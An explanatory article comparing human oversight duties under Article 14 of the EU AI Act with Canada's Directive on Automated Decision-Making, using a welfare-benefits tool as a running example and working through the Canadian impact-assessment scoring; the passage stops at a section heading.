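# Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

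## What are the two rules, and whom do they bind?

Human oversight duties require a person to watch, check or correct an automated system while it is in use. Governments write them mainly for systems that help to decide something about somebody. For example, a woman applies for a disability benefit. Software compares her form with income records and past cases and recommends a refusal, and a caseworker reads the recommendation and signs the letter. If the software has mistaken another person's income for hers, the caseworker is the last person who can catch the error before she goes without the money. But the caseworker will not catch it if they cannot see what the recommendation is based on, or if they have four minutes for the file and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions. Oversight duties are meant to ensure that the person in the caseworker's position can intervene.

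Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires certain systems to be built so that people can oversee them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is greatest. It comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. Both rules would apply to the benefit case. The AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer.

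The overseer is the person responsible for oversight, which here means the caseworker and elsewhere could mean a visa officer or a recruiter. An override is a human decision that departs from or reverses the system's output, as when the caseworker grants the benefit despite the system's recommendation. An override makes the decision worse if the system was right, so a high override rate may indicate that overseers are alert or merely that they are stubborn.

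Automation bias is the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on an automated system's output. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* uses the term in much the same sense, for a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Psychologists sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission occurs when a person misses something because the system gives no warning. For example, a caseworker never looks at a mismatched income record because the system didn't flag it. An error of commission occurs when a person follows the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, a caseworker signs a recommended refusal even though payslips in the file show that the applicant qualifies. A safeguard against one kind of error may do little about the other. Making officials give reasons whenever they accept a recommendation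 might prevent some errors of commission, but it cannot alert them to a problem the system failed to flag.

### The AI Act: product-safety law for public and private bodies

The AI Act is an EU regulation that has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in every member state without the need for national legislation. It is modelled on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers must show that a product meets a list of requirements before they sell it, and professional users must follow the instructions. Human oversight is one of these requirements, and others cover data quality, record-keeping and accuracy.

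Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A smaller set falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority. Either can be a company or a public body. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who place AI systems on the Union market, wherever they are established. If a software firm in Toronto sold the benefits tool to a welfare agency in Lisbon, the firm would be the provider and the agency the deployer. An agency that built the tool itself would be both. The caseworker would be neither, because the Act treats overseers as people whom others must equip for the task and places its duties on the organisations around them.

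Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, which are a minority of all AI systems and face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law provides for a third-party conformity assessment, which is an examination by an outside body. Software that helps to control a medical device is a typical case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route somewhat. Software used only for convenience, user assistance, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger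 health or safety.

Among the products listed in Annex I, Article 14 applies directly only to those in Section A. For those in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and trains, EU lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into each sector's rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The oversight requirements for an AI safety component in an industrial press will therefore come from the machinery regulation, once the Commission has added them.

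Annex III, the other route, classifies systems by use and is the one that matters for decisions about people. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and migration and border control among its fields. The rest are law enforcement, the courts and democratic processes, and essential public and private services. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. A bank's credit-scoring model and a welfare office's eligibility tool are therefore subject to the same article.

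Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. A listed system that profiles individuals, however, is always high-risk. The provider makes the initial assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the document. But the provider still has a financial incentive to conclude that the system is not high-risk and that Article 14 therefore does not apply.

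### Canada's directive: an instruction to federal departments

Canada's directive is an internal government instruction that Parliament never voted on, unlike an EU directive, which is a form of legislation. In a consultation deck, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2022), the Board's administrative arm, described Treasury Board directives as setting mandatory requirements for how federal organisations operate. The directive binds departments in that sense, and those that ignore it face consequences within the administration, but it places no duty on private companies.

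The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for meeting its requirements, unless the head of the department names someone else. The directive affects software vendors only through their contracts. For example, a department that buys a proprietary system must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test it.

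The directive's purpose also differs from the Act's. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the government's internal wiki, it is there to keep automation compatible with the principles of administrative law, such as legality and procedural fairness. Its trigger is accordingly a decision, where the Act's is a type of product. The Government of Canada breaks the test into five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

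- A department uses it. The term takes in about 97 federal institutions.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning an official's decision, under legal powers, that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, so that its output touches real cases. A pilot on live applications counts, and a trial on sample data does not.

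The third and fourth conditions cover a wide range of systems. A system is in scope whether it makes the final decision alone or only produces a score or summary that an officer reads while making the decision. It need not involve AI. Scoring rules written by experienced officers can qualify because they substitute for judgment, whereas the AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The guide excludes tasks that require no judgment, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field or applying an age limit of 18 that is explicit in the regulations.

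But the directive has some large exclusions. It does not cover a system from before April 2020 until the department modifies it significantly, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities or using it for a new group of clients. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that leaves the model's functioning much the same do not count as significant modifications. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute, which is a considerable gap because the agency assesses nearly every Canadian adult's taxes and also pays family benefits. The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the legal definition of a department, although the Department of National Defence falls within it.

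National security systems are also out of scope under a separate government policy. The Government of Canada asks departments that use such systems for administrative decisions to voluntarily meet every requirement they can without harming national security, which might mean all of them except certain disclosures. Any department can also apply to a central review board for an exception from a particular requirement.

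For systems in scope, the amount of human involvement depends on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels.

The directive took effect in April 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised it several times since. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced the revision of 25 April 2023, which extended the directive to internal matters such as hiring and the security screening of federal employees, and required departments to publish the impact assessment before launching a system. Another update came in mid-2025, according to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a bulletin from the online advertising industry. Before that update, the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed requiring formal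 approval of each assessment and excluding fewer organisations. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now lists formal approval as a duty.

### When Article 14 starts to apply

Canadian departments have worked under their rule for years, but as of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any provider or deployer in Europe. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

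The wording of Article 14, on human oversight, has not changed. The European Commission's consolidated version of the Act as at 27 July 2026 marks every amended passage, and Article 14 has no marks. Its scope could still narrow, because a new paragraph in Article 2 provides for limits on applying individual requirements, including Article 14, to products in Section A of Annex I where sectoral law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III, so Article 14 would still apply in full to a benefits tool or a CV filter.

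The European Union's official reason for the delay is that necessary preparations were late, in particular the creation of national authorities and harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard which, once officially referenced, gives a presumption of compliance to those who follow it. Without one, providers have little guidance on how much human oversight is enough, because Article 14 uses words like "appropriate" and "commensurate". Among the critics, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that the proposal amounted to a strategy of "deregulate to accelerate" that would harm consumers. Both accounts can be true, since the standards were late and the delay leaves people whom these systems assess without the Act's oversight requirements.

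For some of them, the wait may be much longer than the headline dates suggest. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the requirements begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, the relevant date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider may go on selling identical copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those for private users have none. If the Toronto firm launches its benefits tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the Lisbon agency has until August 2030 to bring its use into line. If the firm launches a CV-screening tool for private employers in the same month and never changes the design, Article 14 may never apply to it.

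## What must an overseer be able to do under Article 14?

Article 14 requires providers to build systems that a person can understand, question, overrule and switch off. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign the people who do this. When the rules eventually apply to the benefits tool, the Toronto firm will be responsible for what the screen allows the caseworker to do, and the Lisbon agency for which caseworker it assigns.

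### What the provider has to build

Under paragraph 1, providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This duty expressly covers "human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alerts and controls a person uses to work with the software. The layout of the caseworker's screen therefore affects whether the system complies. A screen that shows a large red "refuse" but keeps the matched income record three menus down could fall short even if the model is very accurate.

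The phrase "natural persons" means that oversight cannot be left entirely to a second program. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study from KU Leuven in Belgium, gives the monitoring of electricity distribution as a case where machines may be the better supervisors, because the volume of data is far beyond what people can handle. A provider may include automated checks among its tools, but a person must also be able to oversee the system.

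"Effectively" is harder to interpret, and the Act does not define it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance testing is poorly suited to assessing effectiveness. An inspector can check documentation against a list or accuracy against a threshold. But whether oversight works depends partly on who is overseeing the system and under what pressure, so the same interface might work well in one office and badly in another. Because paragraph 1 concerns what people *can* do, one caseworker's missed error would not show whether the design was at fault.

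Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must still meet those requirements, so it cannot supply a poor income-matching model and rely on caseworkers to correct its errors. Oversight is mainly for the risks that remain, such as confusing the rare pair of applicants who share a name and a date of birth. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the Toronto firm sells its tool for ranking files that need a closer look, it can foresee that an office with a backlog will start to treat the ranking as the decision.

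Corrêa and colleagues notice that this purpose leaves out human autonomy, which earlier EU ethics guidelines had linked to oversight. Under paragraph 2, oversight that never reduces a risk has therefore failed. If oversight existed to protect autonomy, a person's involvement might have some value even when that person changed nothing. Corrêa and colleagues also read the reference to fundamental rights as covering discrimination, so overseers are supposed to counteract biased outputs as well as plain mistakes. They admit that this may be a high expectation.

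Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build the benefits tool so that the "refuse" button stays inactive until the caseworker has opened the income record. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a second caseworker reads every refusal.

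In both cases the provider chooses the measures, which Corrêa and colleagues see as a weakness. The deployer knows the setting in which people will use the system, yet the Act treats it as merely carrying out the provider's plan. The Toronto firm may not know that caseworkers in Lisbon get four minutes per file. Article 9(5) obliges providers to take into account the expertise they can expect of a deployer, and Article 72, on monitoring after sale, allows them to learn from deployers whether the measures work, but only once the tool is already being used to judge people. Corrêa and colleagues want the two sides to talk before first use, which the Act does not require. A national ministry could probably insist on this in its contract, but a small town buying the same software off the shelf would find that harder.

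### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. Applied to the benefits tool, the five abilities look roughly like this:

- **Understand and monitor.** The caseworker knows what the tool can and cannot do, for instance that it is unreliable for self-employed people, and can notice when it malfunctions.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The paragraph singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for a person's decision, and the benefits tool is one.
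- **Interpret the output.** A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that the applicant is ineligible, or only that 80% of applicants scored lower. The caseworker has to know which.
- **Disregard, override or reverse.** The caseworker can set a recommendation aside, or decide not to use the tool at all for a particular file.
- **Intervene or stop.** Someone can interrupt the tool with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

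Corrêa and colleagues sort the abilities in Article 14 into understanding and acting, and place monitoring in both groups. They also note that the Act never defines what exactly people must oversee. This gap matters for monitoring. A caseworker who reads one file at a time can catch a wrong income figure but has almost no chance of noticing that the tool refuses applicants from one district twice as often as others, because that pattern only appears when somebody adds up hundreds of cases. An agency that wants to detect it needs a second kind of overseer, whose screen shows results across many cases, and Article 14 leaves the provider to work this out.

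The fourth ability includes disregarding an output and reversing one, which happen at different times. An overseer can disregard a recommendation with a click. But if the tool has already stopped a payment, reversing that means finding the case, restoring the benefit and paying the arrears, and the software has to support all of these steps.

Stopping a system can also be complicated. When the benefits tool halts, applications pile up and staff process them by hand, which is slow but safe enough. But suddenly halting a smart insulin pump, one of the running examples in a guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), could harm the patient. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that lets the underlying process recover.

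The system must enable all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which probably spares providers some pointless work. A stop button matters more on a machine that acts from second to second than on software that scores a batch of applications overnight and then waits. But the wording leaves open whether a provider may drop an ability or only scale it down, how deep the overseer's understanding must go, and how quickly a stop must take effect. The text gives no numerical thresholds. The provider answers these questions first, at the design stage, and has an interest in answers that cost less to implement. A regulator may later disagree, arguing from paragraph 3 that greater risk calls for stronger measures.

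The word "enabled" also softens the requirement. A system may meet paragraph 4 even if the caseworker using it has been able to override it for three years and never has.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. AESIA contrasts these systems with those that compare a person with a small, preselected group, as when a phone unlocks or a door opens for staff. Searching a large population creates many more chances of a false match.

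If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. That figure may rise towards one in ten if they look at the same blurred still and the second can see that the first has already clicked "confirm". Most of the rule's value therefore depends on the word "separately". Requiring both reviewers to agree also means rejecting more genuine matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one genuine match in ten, the rule will reject about 19 in a hundred.

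The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because that judgment has to be made in law, and member states may reach different conclusions. AESIA names border control as a common use of biometric identification, so the exception could remove the rule from many of the cases where it would matter most. Paragraph 5 does not require a check by one person instead. The rest of Article 14 still applies, but its requirements are flexible.

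### The overseer's competence, authority and materials

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the caseworker, authority would have to mean being able to grant a benefit against the recommendation without a supervisor's permission. Competence may involve two separate skills, doing the job well and judging software that does part of it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, made this point about judges to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Judges have plenty of judicial training, but Walter knew of little research on how to improve their judgment of AI advice.

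Corrêa and colleagues draw on earlier literature to identify three common reasons why human oversight makes no difference: overseers have too little time, too little training, or no formal power to overrule the machine. Article 26(2) explicitly covers training and power but doesn't mention time. A regulator could, and probably should, interpret "support" to include time, but an agency that allows four minutes per file could reply that nobody has set a minimum.

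Under Article 26(3), the deployer is otherwise free to organise how it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom brings a responsibility to identify the overseers' tasks and test those tasks before assigning them. Otherwise the burden falls on the individual caseworker, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". This is a sensible argument about what the Act should mean, but the text contains no explicit duty to run such a test.

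Two other articles give the overseer information to work with. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. It also requires instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and oversight measures, including the technical measures that help with interpretation. The benefits tool's instructions should include the warning about self-employed applicants. The instructions go to the deployer, however, so someone at the agency still has to condense a long manual into something a caseworker will remember.

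Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that its behaviour can be traced. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person took. An agency using the system can then count how often its staff depart from the recommendations, and can later check a sample of those cases to estimate how often the staff were right.

Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for considering only the benefits of transparency. People often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without working through its reasoning, so an explanation can raise trust in software that is malfunctioning. This is a reason for the designer of the caseworker's screen to show the payslip and the income record side by side instead of adding another paragraph of reasons.

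### No requirement that a human make each decision

Article 14 does not require a person to make or approve every decision. Parts of its wording imply that some systems will act without this approval. Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's "level of autonomy", and paragraph 4 mentions systems that advise human decision-makers as only one kind. Paragraph 5 comes closest to a general human check, but it covers a single technology. The Lisbon agency could in principle satisfy Article 14 while letting the tool award or refuse benefits by itself, if trained staff monitored it and could reverse its decisions or stop it. Other EU law, in particular the data-protection rules on solely automated decisions, might still forbid this.

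An agency also cannot escape Article 14 by having a caseworker sign everything. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

AESIA's guideline goes further than the Act on this point. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends what engineers call "human in the loop", where a person validates each action before it takes effect, even where volumes are high. It advises against what they call "human on the loop", where the system acts alone and a person reviews the results and can reverse them, because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to undo. In one of its examples, a system proposes financial aid for families, and an official should go through the applications one by one and validate each amount.

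Following that advice costs money. An office that receives 10,000 applications a month and spends 20 minutes on each needs about 3,300 working hours a month, or roughly two dozen full-time staff. If it spent four minutes on each, it would still have a human in the loop but would need only five people.

### AESIA's guideline

AESIA wrote the guideline as part of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities test the Act's requirements together. The guideline is not legally binding. The current version dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to update it after the adoption of the Digital Omnibus.

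Its most distinctive proposal is a "forced error" mode, a setting the provider builds in to make the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice the errors. In the family-aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a planted error in live work could become a real one.

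Planting errors in case files is a better test than asking staff whether they have read the manual, since it produces evidence about behaviour. But people who know they are being tested will look harder than they do late in the day with forty files left, so a good result shows that staff can catch an error and is weaker evidence that they will. A bad result would still be hard to dismiss, and an agency whose caseworkers accepted most of the planted errors would have good reason to delay the launch.

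AESIA also recommends ending training with an assessment, so that the organisation knows whether people understood it. It advises that interfaces use language suited to each kind of user. An aid official needs to see whether the system follows the policy and treats similar families alike, while a technician needs the same information in technical terms.

### The draft European standard

Once it exists, the harmonised standard on oversight will carry more legal weight than any such guideline. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards. It adds that the presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that disagrees has to show that the system does not comply.

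CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, are well behind schedule. They missed a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presented as compatible with inclusive, high-quality work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), a trade union bulletin, reported that one measure allows a draft that wins its vote after public comment to be published without the usual second, formal vote.

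The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. AESIA's guideline refers to an earlier plan in which one document, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and oversight. That document now covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The German standards institute, DIN, published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells copies from 105.20 euros.

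The draft's table of contents, which DIN provides free of charge, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for a check before every decision, so the draft seems to follow the Act more closely on this point than AESIA does. Other headings cover how fast an overseer must react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and a clause limiting how much remaining risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. For remote biometric identification, it covers how to prevent unreviewed matches from getting through and keep reviewers independent of each other.

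These headings touch on many of the points that Article 14 leaves vague. How much the standard adds will depend on whether the clauses under them set firm thresholds or only require providers to document their own choices.

After the vote and the handling of comments, CEN and CENELEC still have to publish the standard. The Commission then reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once that reference is published. So far one AI Act standard has completed these steps, EN 18286 on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and entered into force on 14 October, after the reference appeared in the Official Journal. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the oversight standard by the end of August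 2027 for providers of Annex III systems to have it before the requirements apply on 2 December.

Critics also worry about who can see the standards bodies' work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called on the Commission to ensure that these bodies work more openly. The concern is reasonable because their committees will in effect decide what "effectively" means for most providers.

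DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists draft international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It may help providers, but following it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act unless it is adopted as a European standard and the Commission publishes the reference.

### What the Commission has published

The European Commission has not yet issued guidelines on Article 14. In May 2026 it released drafts on the prior question of which systems count as high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would be the place for advice on oversight. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.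 Comments on the drafts closed on 23 June 2026, and *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, found no clear date for a final version.

For deployers, the promised guidelines matter more than the standard. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system. Article 26(2) is not among them, and according to DIN the oversight draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Toronto firm can therefore expect a detailed document to design against. The Lisbon agency has to decide how many caseworkers to hire, how to train them and how long each may spend on a file. Until the Commission writes the guidelines, the agency has only the phrase "necessary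 support" in Article 26(2) to work from.

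## When does Canada's directive require a human to decide?

Under Canada's directive, a human must make the final decision when a system is at impact Level III or IV, while a system at Level I or II may decide by itself. A department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines which of the four levels applies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead leaves providers to judge how much oversight a system needs.

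If a federal department in Ottawa bought the Toronto firm's benefits tool and the tool scored 54%, a caseworker would have to decide every claim. At 46%, the directive would allow the tool to refuse claims without anyone reading the files.

The 2023 text of the directive drew this line between Levels II and III. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat circulated for consultation that November, kept it there. The draft is not law, and an updated directive replaced the 2023 text in mid-2025. On its current assessment page, last modified on 28 May 2026, the Secretariat confirms that human involvement still increases with the impact level.

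### What each level requires

Appendix C of the directive lists the requirements that vary by level. The following were the most relevant to oversight in the 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Human role | Peer review | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | System may decide alone | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | System may decide alone | One expert | Documentation | None |
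| III | 51–75% | Intervention points and a final human decision | One expert | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Intervention points and a final human decision | Two experts | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, usually a deputy minister. A committee of cabinet decides whether a department can launch a Level IV system, the riskiest kind.

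At Levels III and IV, decisions need "specific human intervention points" during the process, and a human must make the final decision. The 2023 text does not define an intervention point. For the benefits tool, one might come when the software finds a mismatch between a claimant's form and her income record, and a caseworker must review both before the file moves on. The requirement for a final human decision covers only the last step, so the tool could still settle intermediate matters alone, such as which claims go into a fast queue.

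At Levels I and II, the directive allows decisions to be made without human involvement but doesn't require it, so a department can still keep a caseworker. The directive's human-involvement row doesn't distinguish between refusals and approvals. Many people would worry less about software that could only approve claims, because a claimant who is paid by mistake is usually better off than one who is refused by mistake.

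A Level II score does not by itself make automatic refusals lawful. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, partly to confirm that the programme has the authority to automate. If a statute requires an official to decide, an official must do so whatever the score.

The directive also describes the levels in words. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version, Level II decisions have moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, while Level III decisions have high, ongoing effects that are possibly difficult to reverse. A refused disability benefit could fit either description. The department can pay the arrears after a successful appeal, but the claimant may have lost her home by then. In such cases, departments go by the score, because they must apply the requirements that the assessment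 determines.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total, that determine the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, determine a separate mitigation score for the steps the department takes to manage those risks. Departments answer all the questions themselves, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the system's design.

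Most of the risk points come from questions about data (up to 55) and impact (up to 52). The rest come from questions about the project's circumstances (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) gives the wording of the questions as revised that spring. In the impact section, the department estimates how reversible a decision is, how long its effects could last, and how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or finances. In the data section, it reports details such as whether the system uses personal information, how secret the input data is, and who collected it.

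Because of this weighting, a system's level depends on more than the harm a wrong decision would do. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, well inside Level II. No real system would score this way, since software that makes grave decisions about people will almost always get points for using personal information. But even with the maximum impact score, a system needs about 35 points from other areas to reach Level III.

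Two tools that make the same decision can therefore be assigned different levels. If the Ottawa department used a simple set of rules and one database, the tool would probably score lower than an opaque model that used six. This is partly reasonable, because officials can inspect simple rules more easily and are more likely to find errors in them. But a claimant wrongly refused by the simple tool is no better off than one wrongly refused by the opaque model, and she may be less likely to have a caseworker.

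The department may not know all the answers, especially at the start of a project, and is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions it makes an uncertain system look safer. Suppose the benefits tool would score 92 points with full information, but the department can't answer questions that account for eight of those points. It will record 84 points, or just under 50%, and the tool will drop from Level III to Level II.

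A second assessment should correct some of this, because departments should know far more about the system by the time they complete it. They fill in the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the second set of results on the government's open-data portal. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes or are at Level III or IV.

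In the assessment, the department has to state whether it plans full automation, in which the system makes the decision, or partial automation, in which the system supports an officer. If the answer affects the score, as its place in the impact section suggests, then planning to keep an officer could help place the system at a level where the directive doesn't require one. Removing the officer from the process later would change the system's role and require a new assessment, but the system might still be rated Level II.

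The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the scale over time. An earlier version of the questionnaire had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. The area about the system, which carried no points in that version, now carries up to 17. Older scores are therefore hard to compare with new ones, and a system near a boundary could move to another level on reassessment even if nothing about it had changed. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, says that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress.

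### How a deduction can remove the human decision

The department can deduct 15% of the raw score only if it has earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points, or 62 of the 77. The score after this step, called the current score in the tool, determines the level.

Suppose the Ottawa department gives the benefits tool 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 30 for impact and 27 for data. The calculation then runs as follows:

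- The raw score is 92, or 54% of 169, which is Level III.
- With 62 mitigation points, the department deducts 15% of 92, or 13.8 points.
- The current score is 78.2, or 46% of 169, which is Level II.

The deduction would remove the directive's requirement that a caseworker make the final decision on every claim. Under the 2023 text, it would also remove other safeguards, including the deputy head's approval, the training courses for staff and the duty to publish a plain-language account of how the system works. Anyone who still worked with the tool would be entitled only to documentation. Peer review by one expert would still be required, because that requirement was the same for Levels II and III.

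Any raw score from 87 to 99 would drop from Level III to Level II in the same way. The deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level. A system that starts near the bottom of Level IV can fall to Level III, where a human must still make the final decision but the deputy head gives approval instead of the Treasury Board.

The official case for rewarding mitigation is proportionality. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses the raw score to measure the risks of automating a decision and the mitigation score to measure how the department manages them, and it wants requirements to match the resulting level. On this view, a tool with tested data, a complete audit trail and a working appeals process should face lighter requirements than the same tool without them. The deduction also encourages departments to add safeguards early, while the design is still easy to change, and a few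 token measures will not reach the 80% threshold.

But points for one safeguard can make up for the lack of another, even though the two protect against different problems. A department can earn mitigation points by removing identifying details from personal data, keeping the system off the internet, or recording which version of the software it used. These are good practices, but none of them helps a woman assessed on somebody else's income record. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify if it earned 62 of the other 67. Departments also earn points for some things the directive already requires, such as testing for bias and offering a way to challenge a decision.

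No mitigation question covers whether a human makes the final decision, so a department that stops using caseworkers loses no mitigation points. The change might add risk points through the question on full automation, but in this example the tool would stay at Level II even if its raw score rose by seven points.

The argument from proportionality seems stronger for some requirements than for others. Approval by a senior official is largely a check on whether the department has managed the risks, so it's reasonable to relax it when there is good evidence that the department has. A final human decision is meant to catch the errors that remain after the other measures. Better data and testing make these errors rarer, but each one harms the claimant as much as before. How much protection claimants lose without a caseworker's final decision depends on how often caseworkers catch such errors.

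The Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures in Appendix C does not change a system's impact level. Only a new assessment can do that. If the Ottawa department scores the tool at Level III during design and then holds the required training courses, the tool stays at Level III. But if those courses help the tool reach 62 mitigation points in the second assessment, it moves to Level II, where the 2023 text did not require the courses.

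### Two published scores

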